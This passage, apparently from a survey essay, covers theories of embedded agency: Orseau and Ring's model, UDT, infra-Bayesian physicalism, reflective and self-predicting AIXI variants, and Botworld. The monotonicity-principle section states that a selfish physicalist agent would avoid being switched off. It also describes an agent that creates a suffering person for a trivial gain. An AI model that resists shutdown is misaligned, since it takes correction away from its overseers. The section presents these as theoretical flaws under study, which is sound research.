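A technician who corrects the draft, or a magnet that scrambles it, is part of step 3. An agent in this model can in principle predict that people will fit it with new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine can't predict this, although a Gödel machine could accept new code that came with a proof. The model also rules out an agent that eventually does as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that gives that program a reward of 0 at every step and gives all others 1.

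An outside device with unlimited speed still runs the code in this model. Orseau and Ring's second model removes the device, so that the environment computes the agent as it computes everything else:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π_t is the string of bits that occupies the agent's part of the world at step *t*. The designers write the first string, π₁, which can be at most *l̃* bits long. ρ gives the probability of each later string, given the earlier ones. The utility function *u* assigns each history a value between 0 and 1, and the weights γ_t, which add up to 1, set how much each step counts.

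Where AIXI's formula has a "max" at every future step, this one has a single "max", at the start. Once the program is running, its choices are physical events like any others, and only the programmers exercise what Orseau and Ring call genuine choice. (They add that the programmers are part of the environment too.)

Their example is a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid world like Cai's. Utility is 1 while one part of the pattern, its "heart", stays intact. Gliders, small shapes that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. If the risk is 1% per step, the heart lasts about 100 steps on average. If the designers can use some of their bits for a shield that halves the risk, it lasts about 200, and the formula gives the shielded pattern a higher score. If gliders arrive unpredictably, the best pattern may be one that watches for them and learns. In the same way, a program that drops an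 anvil on its own hardware scores badly because ρ describes what happens next, regardless of what the program believes.

The formula therefore covers death, damage and upgrades, but it doesn't describe how the best program reasons. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that it sidesteps self-reference, because it ranks programs by their results, whether or not they reason about themselves. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the most extreme model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Soares objects more specifically that the formula needs a ρ that already contains the designers' beliefs about the universe, which a theory of induction was supposed to provide. Orseau and Ring themselves say that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ. Both criticisms are fair, but they don't invalidate the formula if it is read, as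 it best is, as an exact statement of what a designer wants. Vanessa Kosoy told AXRP in 2022 that the approach "did not really take off".

### Soares's two problems

Soares thought that researchers should state the embedded agent's problem properly before looking for a solution. Solomonoff's theory shows what such a statement looks like. Its problem is to find the predictor *A* with the highest score

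$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\ell(M)}\, S_M(A)$$

where *M* ranges over machines that print bits, and *S_M*(*A*) adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that *A* gave to the bits *M* actually printed. A predictor that always gives the correct bit 0.9 loses about 10.5 points over 100 bits, and one that always gives it 0.5 loses about 69. Solomonoff induction is an idealised answer to this question, and AIXI is the answer to a similar one in which total reward replaces the prediction score.

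Naturalised induction, the first of Soares's problems, is the problem of finding a comparable score for the case where *M* contains and computes *A*. The old score fails in this case because an embedded predictor, unlike Solomonoff's, can do more than predict. It could cover its camera, predict darkness forever and lose almost no points.

In the second problem, naturalised interaction, the agent also has to act, and without AIXI's boundary the word "if" no longer has a clear meaning. Suppose a deterministic agent is part of a deterministic world and will go left. Soares asks what it means to talk about what would happen if the part of the world labelled "agent" produced a different output.

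Soares proposed no agent, so his paper is mainly useful as a checklist of what a design needs: the set of worlds, the score and the weighting that naturalised induction lacks, and a meaning for "if".

### Following the consequences of one's own output

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, treats that "if" as a question about mathematics. From Fermat's Last Theorem, anyone can predict that no working computer will ever find a counterexample to it, whatever the computer is made of. What an algorithm outputs on a given input is also a mathematical fact, and it too has consequences for physical objects. An agent can therefore ask what would follow in each possible world if its algorithm gave a certain output. Roughly, it chooses

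$$f^* = \arg\max_{f} \sum_{w} P(w)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(w) \mid \text{my algorithm computes } f\,\big]$$

where *f* assigns an action to every possible sequence of inputs, *w* is a possible world with fixed weight *P*(*w*), and *U* is the agent's utility function over worlds.

This formula does not assume that the agent's hardware will survive. In a 2014 discussion under one of Bensinger's essays, a participant worked through the anvil problem. The agent looks for everything in each world that depends logically on its output. If dropping the anvil would leave much less that depends on its output, dropping it is a bad idea under most goals. A faster processor would let the agent's later outputs influence more of the world, which gives the agent a reason to want one. The same participant thought the hard part would be building a machine that follows the mathematical definition closely enough.

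In that discussion, Dai asked Bensinger whether he was spending a lot of time on a solved problem. An agent may be unsure whether a certain computer is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem, or whether a certain robot is running the agent's own algorithm. Dai regarded these as cases of one problem, which any generally intelligent machine has to solve if it uses mathematics to predict physical things. A machine that solved it would need no bridge hypotheses specific to agents and their experiences.

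Yudkowsky agreed that UDT plausibly answers part of the question about bridge rules, but he listed several things that it leaves open:

- what weights to give the possible worlds
- how to find the processes in a world that compute the same thing as the agent
- how to reason with a model smaller than the world, without simulating every atom
- how an agent made of parts should modify itself
- how to learn when nothing fixes in advance which events count as sensory input

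Dai accepted that the weights were an unsolved problem. He thought it plausible that a good theory of logical uncertainty would also explain how to reason with a smaller model and how to reason about oneself. He saw no difficulty with sensory input, because a preprocessor could convert the data to a digital format and pass it to UDT.

Yudkowsky replied with the case of an agent that adds a new sensor. UDT chooses *f* for inputs of a certain form, and the new sensor changes that form. Treating the upgraded machine as a successor that the old one builds brings back the Löbian obstacle. He found it more natural for an agent to have a revisable bridge hypothesis, so it could decide to treat arbitrary events in its memory chips as observations.

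They also disagreed about what counts as a solution. Dai thought it was enough to reduce one problem to another that somebody has to solve anyway. Bensinger answered that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or we learn something from it. Dai seems to have been right that an agent needs no separate kind of law for its own experiences. But the reduction depends heavily on a theory of logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory can't serve as that theory because, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, an ideal Bayesian knows every consequence of its beliefs. Logical induction can do part of what is needed, but it doesn't identify which physical objects are running which computation.

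### Beliefs about physics and computation together

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) illustrates one of its reasons for abandoning the Cartesian framework with an example. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, so that every pixel turns black. A Cartesian agent takes seriously the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels go black, and that some constant of nature then doubles. "All pixels black" is a very short description of an input, so the exception adds few bits to the hypothesis's description.

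This weakens Cyan's defence of AIXI. Cyan argued that an exception to the laws of physics makes a program longer, which is true if the program has to describe a particular lump of matter. But AIXI's programs have to compute the camera's image anyway, so an exception triggered by that image adds little to their length. In a theory written in terms of particles and fields, the same exception would need a long description of the camera.

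"Infra-Bayesian" refers to a general theory of learning for agents whose hypothesis class may not contain the true world. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day, and the bits on even days follow a simple rule while those on odd days are too complicated to model. A Bayesian agent has to give the odd bits some probabilities, and if these are badly wrong, it may never learn the even ones either. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe the even bits and leave the odd ones unconstrained. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent judges each policy by the worst result the set allows.

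A physicalist hypothesis of this kind covers two things at once:

- **Γ, the computational universes.** Each member of Γ is like an answer sheet that gives a result for every program under consideration. Most of the sheets contain mistakes.
- **Φ, the physical universes.** Each member is a complete physical history. One hypothesis may describe histories in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields.

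The agent's beliefs link the two. For example, it may not know what a program will output but still be sure that the output will appear on a certain screen.

### Which programs a world runs

Kosoy and Appel then need to work out which programs a physical world runs. They say that a world runs a program if the world would look different had the program given a different output. They make this precise with a mathematical operation called the bridge transform, which adds a third element to the agent's beliefs, a set α of answer sheets that the physical world leaves possible. If every sheet in α gives 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, the world has computed 7 × 9. If the sheets disagree, the world hasn't computed it, so nobody there has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out seven rows of nine stones.

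The bridge transform accepts a belief about these three elements if it passes two tests:

1. The correct answer sheet is always in α.
2. Take any rule that swaps answer sheets for other ones, and apply it to the correct sheet. Discard the cases in which the new sheet falls outside α, then ignore α. The result must be a belief about mathematics and physics that the original hypothesis allows.

In other words, one can change any mathematical fact that the physical world doesn't "know" without contradicting the hypothesis.

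Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the only physical fact that might depend on the output is whether a lamp is green or red.

| Chance of green if the output is 0 | Chance of green if the output is 1 | Overlap | Chance that the world runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 30% | 0.5 | At least 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | Anything from 0 to 100% |

In the second row, the overlap is 0.3 for green plus 0.2 for red, or 0.5. At most this much of the probability could be the same whatever the program outputs.

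The comparison works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. If an agent is certain that 7 × 9 is 63, it has no other answer to compare, so the theory counts the calculation as computed everywhere.

An agent finds itself in a world by applying this test to its own source code, which it can obtain by quining. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its own program with "red room" as the input, and compares the case where the program raises its left arm with the case where it raises its right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world is running the agent on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room without an extra rule to connect particles to pixels.

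Such an agent can represent worlds in which it never exists, worlds in which it exists for a while, and worlds that run it on several different inputs. Two machines that run it on the same input don't count as two agents. Kosoy defended this view in the AXRP interview by asking whether a computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, contains two copies of its program, or whether thicker wires would change the number of copies.

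The agent's goals also concern computations. An agent built to make diamonds would start from a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and it would want the world to run computations in which that theory produces a lot of diamond. It would therefore not have to find atoms in every new theory of physics, which is Soares's ontology identification problem. Kosoy and Appel don't know how to handle a theory that involves chance. The agent also values a simulated diamond as much as a real one, which some designers will find unacceptable.

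Xia would say that AIXI could come to hold such beliefs given enough data, since its hypothesis class contains every computable pattern. Kosoy and Appel reply that the physicalist's weighting of hypotheses refers to the agent's own source code. AIXI has no source code, and a computable agent that scores highly by AIXI's standard must have long code. A highly intelligent Cartesian agent would therefore give physicalism a small initial probability and need a lot of data to change its mind. They note that an intelligent physicalist likewise gives dualism a small initial probability.

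### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, an agent's goals can only favour more computation, an alarming restriction that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. It arises because the theory's bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, since any description of the world may leave out finer details in which more programs run. Suppose an agent would prefer that a certain program didn't run. The agent judges its options by the worst case, in which the program is already running in details the description omits, so the agent's choice makes no difference.

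A selfish physicalist agent treats its own death as equivalent to the worst possible continuation of its life. It would therefore avoid being crushed by an anvil without any special training, but it would also avoid being switched off. It never objects to being copied, because only the best-off copy counts.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates the problem with an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person who will suffer for a hundred years. The agent assumes that any place it hasn't observed, such as the inside of a quark, may be full of identical suffering. If a thousand identical copies are much less than a thousand times as bad as one, another copy adds almost no harm, so the agent creates the person for the sake of the ice cream. The post attributes this result to infra-Bayesianism itself, together with the assumption about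 copies. Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. The physicalist theory allows this because doing so keeps the mathematics well behaved when a description becomes more detailed, so her reply defends infra-Bayesianism in general more than the physicalist version.

Kosoy and Appel had found the principle odd from the start. They thought the most plausible explanation was that people aren't perfect physicalists, so a different theory might be needed to describe human preferences. They also considered that the formalism was wrong, or that people should accept its conclusions. They argued that an AI with this flaw would still do nearly what its user wanted in most situations. It might choose badly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but by then something else would already have gone terribly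 wrong. This argument does little to reassure anyone who thinks preventing suffering should be an ordinary goal.

### The 2025 revision and what it leaves open

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform. The transform starts from the beliefs that pass the two tests and in which the physical world determines as little mathematics as possible, then adds only what consistency requires. An agent can then conclude that a program isn't running, and can prefer that it not run.

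Kosoy and Appel had considered a simpler change of this kind in 2021 and expected it to cause trouble when an agent refines its hypotheses, and the new version does cause that trouble. For example, if a program outputs 1 or 2 and the world has only one possible physical state, an agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the world doesn't run the program. If the agent then narrows its hypothesis to include the fact that the output is 1, it concludes that the world does run the program. The added information has introduced a possibility that the agent had previously excluded. The old transform never does this, and Kosoy has conjectured that this property matters for learning.

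The post calls the lack of a theory of learning the biggest remaining gap. For an ordinary learning agent, researchers try to prove a regret bound, a limit on how much worse it does than an agent that knew the truth from the start. Nobody had yet defined regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible. Traps such as the "Heaven or Hell" problem rule out a general guarantee for learning about the physical world. Kosoy has therefore suggested starting with what an agent can learn about mathematics, where it can safely run a calculation if side effects don't matter.

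Formal guarantees would also require the agent's memory to be uncorrupted, which Orseau and Ring found hard to ensure. The 2021 theory handles this by having the agent count an action as its own only if it follows from a continuous, genuine history. If someone runs the agent's code with false memories, the agent treats the result as an outside event. This makes learning possible in principle, but it doesn't help the agent tell whether its own memories are false.

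Self-modification is another weak point. The agent finds itself by looking for its own source code, and a machine that has rewritten its code no longer runs the program the agent is looking for. Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about the agent's own code as a topic for future work. Kosoy thinks researchers can first study successors in a simpler setting, using an infra-Bayesian agent without physicalism that has a computer to experiment on.

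The calculations are also far beyond any machine if done directly. Thirty programs with one-bit outputs give about a billion possible answer sheets, and the number of possible sets α is 2 raised to that number. Practical work has so far used the worst-case rule without the rest of the theory. For instance, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) recommends the rule for agents whose models may be wrong or whose environment may respond to their policy, but an agent can follow the rule and still be entirely Cartesian.

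## Versions of AIXI that predict their own actions

Infra-Bayesian physicalism replaces most of AIXI's theory, but a less drastic approach keeps the theory and drops the assumption that the agent's actions come from outside its hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that receive each action as an input, so AIXI never considers how likely it was to take that action. Several newer agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent could notice that it makes mistakes when its processor is hot, or that machines built like it tend to do what it does. But it also has to learn to predict its own behaviour, which is very hard because AIXI's behaviour is harder to compute than any hypothesis AIXI considers.

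### Joint AIXI

The simplest version, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's distribution ξ to the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis, so they carried one out. If *h* is the history so far, joint AIXI gives a percept *e* after an action *a* the probability

$$\xi(e \mid h\,a) = \frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}$$

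It then plans ahead with these probabilities, as AIXI does with its own.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, a robot turns left 90% of the time and a light is always green. Under the second, it turns left 10% of the time and the light is always red. The turn doesn't affect the light under either hypothesis. AIXI treats a left turn only as an input, so the probability of green stays at 0.5. Joint AIXI treats the turn as evidence for the first hypothesis and raises the probability of green to 0.9. If Joint AIXI is rewarded for seeing green, it will turn left.

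This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. The inference is reasonable if a common cause connects the robot's turns to the light. But the robot may be turning left only because doing so would be good news, and neither hypothesis accounts for that.

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on the simplest environment they could think of, in which each percept copies the action before it, either 0 or 1. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this pattern, though a person would soon see it. The probability it gives to the correct percept is infinitely often below some fixed number less than 1.

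If that number is 0.9, then after 132 such lapses joint AIXI has given the whole record of percepts a probability below one in a million, and this probability keeps falling towards zero. If the program that copies actions is 20 bits long, AIXI's usual mixture gives the record a probability of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million, however long the record grows. Roughly, joint AIXI does worse because its hypotheses must also predict the actions. The copying rule predicts the percepts perfectly but doesn't predict the actions, so programs that predict the actions better can outweigh it.

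Solomonoff normalisation, which removes the missing probability, largely solves the problem. With this correction, joint AIXI learns every deterministic computable environment that never stops producing percepts. The probability it assigns to the correct next percept approaches 1, whatever the actions were.

Together, the two theorems show that the uncorrected agent in the copying example learns not to expect the wrong percept, but keeps giving some probability to receiving no percept at all. If its designer interprets this missing probability as the probability of death, as Martin and colleagues did, the agent repeatedly gives some probability to being about to die. Normalisation removes this problem, but nobody has shown that normalised joint AIXI learns environments that involve chance, or that it learns as quickly as AIXI does.

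Both theorems allow an adversary to choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assumed this worst case because the agent's real actions come from outside its hypothesis class, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. When joint AIXI chooses its own actions, it may never produce one of the troublesome sequences. The fact that those sequences are uncomputable doesn't rule them out, because the agent's behaviour is uncomputable too. The copying example therefore shows that joint AIXI's learning can fail, but not that it does fail when the agent chooses its own actions.

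### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Joint AIXI would be easier to trust if its own behaviour lay inside its hypothesis class. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains why Solomonoff's predictor can't predict itself. Some of its hypotheses are programs that run forever without printing another symbol. To avoid getting stuck on them, the predictor needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a program will ever stop. But the oracle works only for programs that don't use an oracle themselves, so it can't cover the predictor.

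Agents that predict each other have a similar problem. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that predicts the other's choice by running it, neither program ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup holds the poison by guessing what his opponent expects him to guess.

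A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this regress. It answers questions of the form "does machine *T*, given input *x*, output a 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The machine may toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

This last rule prevents a version of the liar paradox in which a machine asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's prediction.

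| Oracle's answer | What the machine does | Is the answer allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Always outputs 0 | No, because a 1 was not more likely |
| Always no | Always outputs 1 | No, because a 1 was more likely |
| Yes or no, by a fair coin toss | Outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability | Yes, because the probability is exactly ½ |

If a machine may never produce an output, a reflective oracle also divides the probability of that happening among the possible outputs. It does so consistently, including when one machine runs another.

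The first proof that such oracles exist gave no method for finding one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, supplied a method that works through a numbered list of all possible questions:

1. At stage *k*, look for answers to the first *k* questions that refine the previous stage's answers. Each answer is a probability of saying yes, in multiples of 2^(−*k*).
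2. Run the machines in those questions for *k* steps, and check that nothing they output contradicts the answers.
3. If no refinement passes the check, go back and change an earlier answer.

The oracle is limit-computable, which means that the procedure's answers eventually settle, though nobody running it could tell when. Leike and colleagues prove that the oracle is too weak to decide whether programs halt, because its random answers hide too much information.

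### An AIXI inside its own hypothesis class

The hypotheses of reflective AIXI are all the probabilistic Turing machines with access to one particular reflective oracle. A machine of this kind can also compute the agent's weighted mixture of these hypotheses.

It can compute the agent's choices as well, although this takes a trick. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.7 from action α and 0.4 from action β. It describes a machine that outputs a 1 with probability

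$$\frac{1 + V(\alpha) - V(\beta)}{2}$$

which is 0.65 here, and asks the oracle whether this is more than ½. The oracle must answer yes, so the agent takes α. If the two actions are worth exactly the same, the probability is ½, and the oracle may pick either. Without the oracle, a program could compare the two values to more and more decimal places and never find out that they were equal.

Reflective AIXI can therefore consider environments that contain other agents as powerful as itself, which AIXI can't. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They also point out that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate the agent and give an answer whenever its user stops it. No one has shown that this is possible for AIXI's exact choices.

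Reflective AIXI is still Cartesian, because each of its hypotheses takes its actions as inputs. It could predict how a blow to the head would change the behaviour of an identical robot across the room, but not that a blow to its own head would change its choices.

### Learning to play against equals

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied agents whose hypotheses include each other. In their model, players repeat a known game and choose the best response to their beliefs about each other. They showed that if each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone.

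Large sets of strategies that meet this condition are hard to find. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one suitable set contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the set. But if the set also includes "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may lie outside the set. Adding that response changes the players' beliefs, which changes the best response again.

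The set of all strategies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute avoids this regress. Leike and colleagues prove that it contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the whole set.

They also show that a grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know which game they are playing. Suppose the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three. The second could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. But if both have dogmatic priors, they expect any departure from their current strategies to bring zero reward forever, so neither will ever change.

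Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they are initially unaware that other players exist. The random choices make them explore, which also exposes them to mistakes they can't undo.

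For games that the players do know, Leike and colleagues had asserted that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied but had not fully proved it. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the proof in 2025. As a consequence, even players who only maximise expected reward learn to randomise. In matching pennies, if they care mostly about the current round, they come close to playing heads half the time. Such players have no reason to randomise unless heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. The oracle makes these exact ties possible because it determines how to fill in the missing probability of machines that never answer.

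This makes the theorem somewhat delicate. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that if someone shifts the players' rewards by small random real numbers, exact ties almost never occur and the players don't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their hypothesis class excludes arbitrary real numbers. They also admit that it is hard to justify assuming that all the players consult the same oracle. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts itself.

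### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment, ξ, and another about its own policy, ζ. At each step it chooses

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a} Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a)$$

where *Q* is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Unlike AIXI, it maximises only over the current action.

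Many learning programs carry out a computationally intensive search through plans and then train a faster policy to imitate the results. Self-AIXI was originally meant to go further and drop the search altogether. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as a learning-based approximation of AIXI and adds that it must still explore enough to learn about the world.

Because Self-AIXI predicts its own policy, it can also expect to make mistakes, whereas AIXI can't expect this of itself. However, an agent that expects mistakes may pass up good opportunities. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates this with the "sink or swim" example. An agent on an island would like to reach a better one. It is an excellent swimmer, but it may stay where it is because it could also choose to sink once in the water.

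Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 0.9 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in because it plans to swim. If Self-AIXI thinks there is an even chance that it would swim, it values the jump at only 0.45 and stays put. It would in fact swim once it was in the water, since that is the better choice there, but it never finds this out because it never jumps.

Catt and colleagues argued, under two assumptions, that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. The first was that the agent's policy lies in its own policy class. They gave no example of such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues later built one with reflective oracles. The second was a condition Catt and colleagues called "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth thinks it more or less assumes the conclusion, since in the island example it amounts to knowing, without ever having jumped, that you would swim.

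Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the need for the second assumption by proving that Self-AIXI eventually comes close to optimal performance if it sometimes acts at random. The agent on the island would sooner or later jump into the water by chance and discover that it can swim.

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, an agent that predicts its "return" rather than its environment or its policy. The return is the total discounted reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps if it takes a given action now. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. It learns from a history in which it has written its past returns. It writes them at regular intervals because it can't know the return from a recent action until the rewards have arrived. They prove that with suitable settings AIQI gets as close to optimal as its designer likes, provided its hypotheses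 include the true pattern of returns, which reflective oracles can ensure. It is the first agent with such a guarantee that doesn't model its environment.

Both results require the agent to explore forever. They therefore share the weakness that Cohen and colleagues found in asymptotically optimal agents, which can destroy themselves by exploring and still count as near-optimal.

### A robot that expects to malfunction

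Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines joint AIXI's single distribution with a reflective oracle and Self-AIXI's one-step planning. With the oracle, the agent's hypothesis class includes its own actions, so the usual learning theorems apply and the failure in the copying example can't occur.

His main example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory. Suppose it has entered one room 20 times and dropped its load on 15 of those visits. Finishing the job there is worth 1, dropping the load is worth 0, and working elsewhere is worth 0.4. AIXI keeps going back because each time it plans to finish the job and expects 1. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its behaviour from its record, so it values the room at about 0.25 and works elsewhere.

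An AIXI that recomputes its past choices could also learn to avoid the room, but the two agents handle crossed wires differently. Suppose interference always swaps left and right. The agent that recomputes its choices can discover the swap and select left when it wants to go right. Self-reflective AIXI records only what the robot did, so it selects right and the robot goes left. Wyeth considers this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that is in control, but it is a disadvantage for a robot with faulty wiring.

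Wyeth also compares Self-AIXI, which keeps separate beliefs about itself and its environment, with self-reflective AIXI, which has a single joint distribution. If both use the same reflective oracle, the probabilities they give to any history differ by at most a constant factor, so either agent can learn what the other assumed at the start. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that a Cartesian boundary protects it. This matters for the wider dispute because it makes the boundary a starting bias that evidence can overcome, rather than a fixed feature of the design. The result holds only for these idealised agents, and Wyeth notes that nobody has proved it for AIXI's ordinary hypotheses.

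Wyeth's main theorem was meant to show that self-trust is enough for good performance. In a deterministic environment, an agent that is almost certain it will keep following its own decision rule should make nearly optimal choices. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it never takes, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The problem resembles the island example, where accurate beliefs about what the agent does on land don't determine what it would do in the water.

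Self-reflective AIXI avoids the division by zero in Demski and Garrabrant's example of the two bills because it gives every finite history a nonzero probability. Wyeth leaves open whether the result of the division is sensible when the probability is extremely small, as it might be after the agent has read its own source code.

### When a choice is evidence about other agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the same idea for groups of agents. Its agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each consisting of the agent's own policy and its environment. An agent can therefore use what it knows about itself to predict others that resemble it. They may resemble it because they share its origin, as copies of the same AI model do, or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a task.

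The effect is clearest in a Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents. With the same payoffs as in the CDT agent's game against its copy (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator), let *m* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice:

$$\text{cooperate: } 2m \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } m + 3(1-m) = 3 - 2m$$

Cooperating is better if *m* is above ¾. For exact copies *m* is 1, so the agent cooperates where CDT would defect.

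The agent can expect similar agents to exist without its designer specifying this, because its prior gives simpler universes more weight. Suppose one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000 bits, but two copies take only slightly more than 1,000, because the description can reuse the same program. The paper proves that under a prior of this kind, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The agent can still learn from evidence that a particular opponent is nothing like it.

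The paper also proves that if such agents have a grain of truth, they approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium". Each agent's policy is then close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices match those of others. These beliefs may be wrong about choices that nobody makes. For example, an agent that always cooperates may believe that if it defected, its partner would too. Because it never defects, it never learns that its partner would have cooperated anyway. Under further conditions, the agents approach an equilibrium based on their actual similarities.

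The paper constructs the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles, to provide the grain of truth. This predictor can reason consistently about universes where other agents also use it. The paper also suggests the theory as an idealised model of agents built on foundation models (large models trained on broad data), since these also predict actions and percepts together.

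### Unlimited computing power

None of these agents has a reason to want a faster processor, because each can calculate whatever its formula requires or consult an oracle that no machine can fully implement. Wyeth and Hutter call this the serious limitation of reflective AIXI and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

Wyeth once hoped to extend the theory of AIXI to limited agents. He tried to design an AIXI that would send a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoning program, but concluded that an agent with AIXI's computing power was too strong for the set-up to be informative. Such an agent would never need a calculator or a notepad, so studying it reveals little about when a limited agent should use one. He no longer believes the theory can directly solve the problems of limited reasoning, though he thinks studying approximations might help.

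He also doubts that Soares's thermometer game exposes a flaw in AIXI. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it can learn that some of them produce heat, just as it would learn the effects of any other action. This seems right for those computations, but the part that chooses them also needs computing power. Unless that part also controls its own running, the same question arises about the heat it produces.

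One could try to approach a limited agent gradually by studying agents with more and more computing power and finding what they have in common. Wyeth warns that the result might depend on how fast the agent's resources grew compared with those of its environment. Reflective oracles don't easily solve this problem, because a program that approximates one can't determine how close its current answers are to the final ones.

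A limited agent that predicts its own actions might notice that it earned more reward after each past upgrade, and so come to value the next one. AIXI's planning rule prevents this. But the theorems about self-predicting agents don't show that a limited agent would learn to value upgrades, or that it could tell a good upgrade from a bad one before installing it.

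## Patch the old design, build a new one, or use one to build the other?

Wyeth's agents can learn that radiation spoils their actions, but nobody has shown that they would value a faster processor. Nobody has yet proved that an agent would learn at all under the fully naturalised theories. A designer who wants a machine that can handle changes to itself therefore has three options, all unfinished: patch a Cartesian design until it behaves well, develop a naturalised one, or have a Cartesian machine help design its replacement. A small game from 2014 shows fairly precisely the benefits and drawbacks of patching.

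### A trade that requires a rewrite

The game takes place in Botworld, a toy environment that MIRI released for studying self-modifying agents. Soares and Benja Fallenstein built it as a cellular automaton whose cells can hold robots and cargo. Each robot carries a simple computer with numbered registers, which other robots can read. An agent's program is therefore an object in the world, unlike in Hutter's framework.

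Soares's Precommitment game has two cells and lasts five steps. The player programs a robot that starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and has shields, so the player's robot can't take the cargo by force. The player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold after the last step.

Omega will swap its $100 for the $1, but only with a robot that has visibly committed itself to the swap. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl to find out what it will do, so it reads the robot's first eight registers instead. These must contain, in a fixed layout, the command to drop the cargo, a short program that issues the command, and loops that make the robot wait before and after. Only after the second wait may the robot run other code. This rule turns away some robots that would have traded honestly,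 but no robot can cheat it. A successful trade goes like this:

1. The robot moves to the right cell.
2. It puts its first eight registers into the required layout, and Omega inspects them.
3. Both robots drop their cargo.
4. The player's robot picks up the $100.
5. It returns to the left cell.

A robot that does this scores $100, while one that stays at home scores $1. Soares published a short, fixed program that wins.

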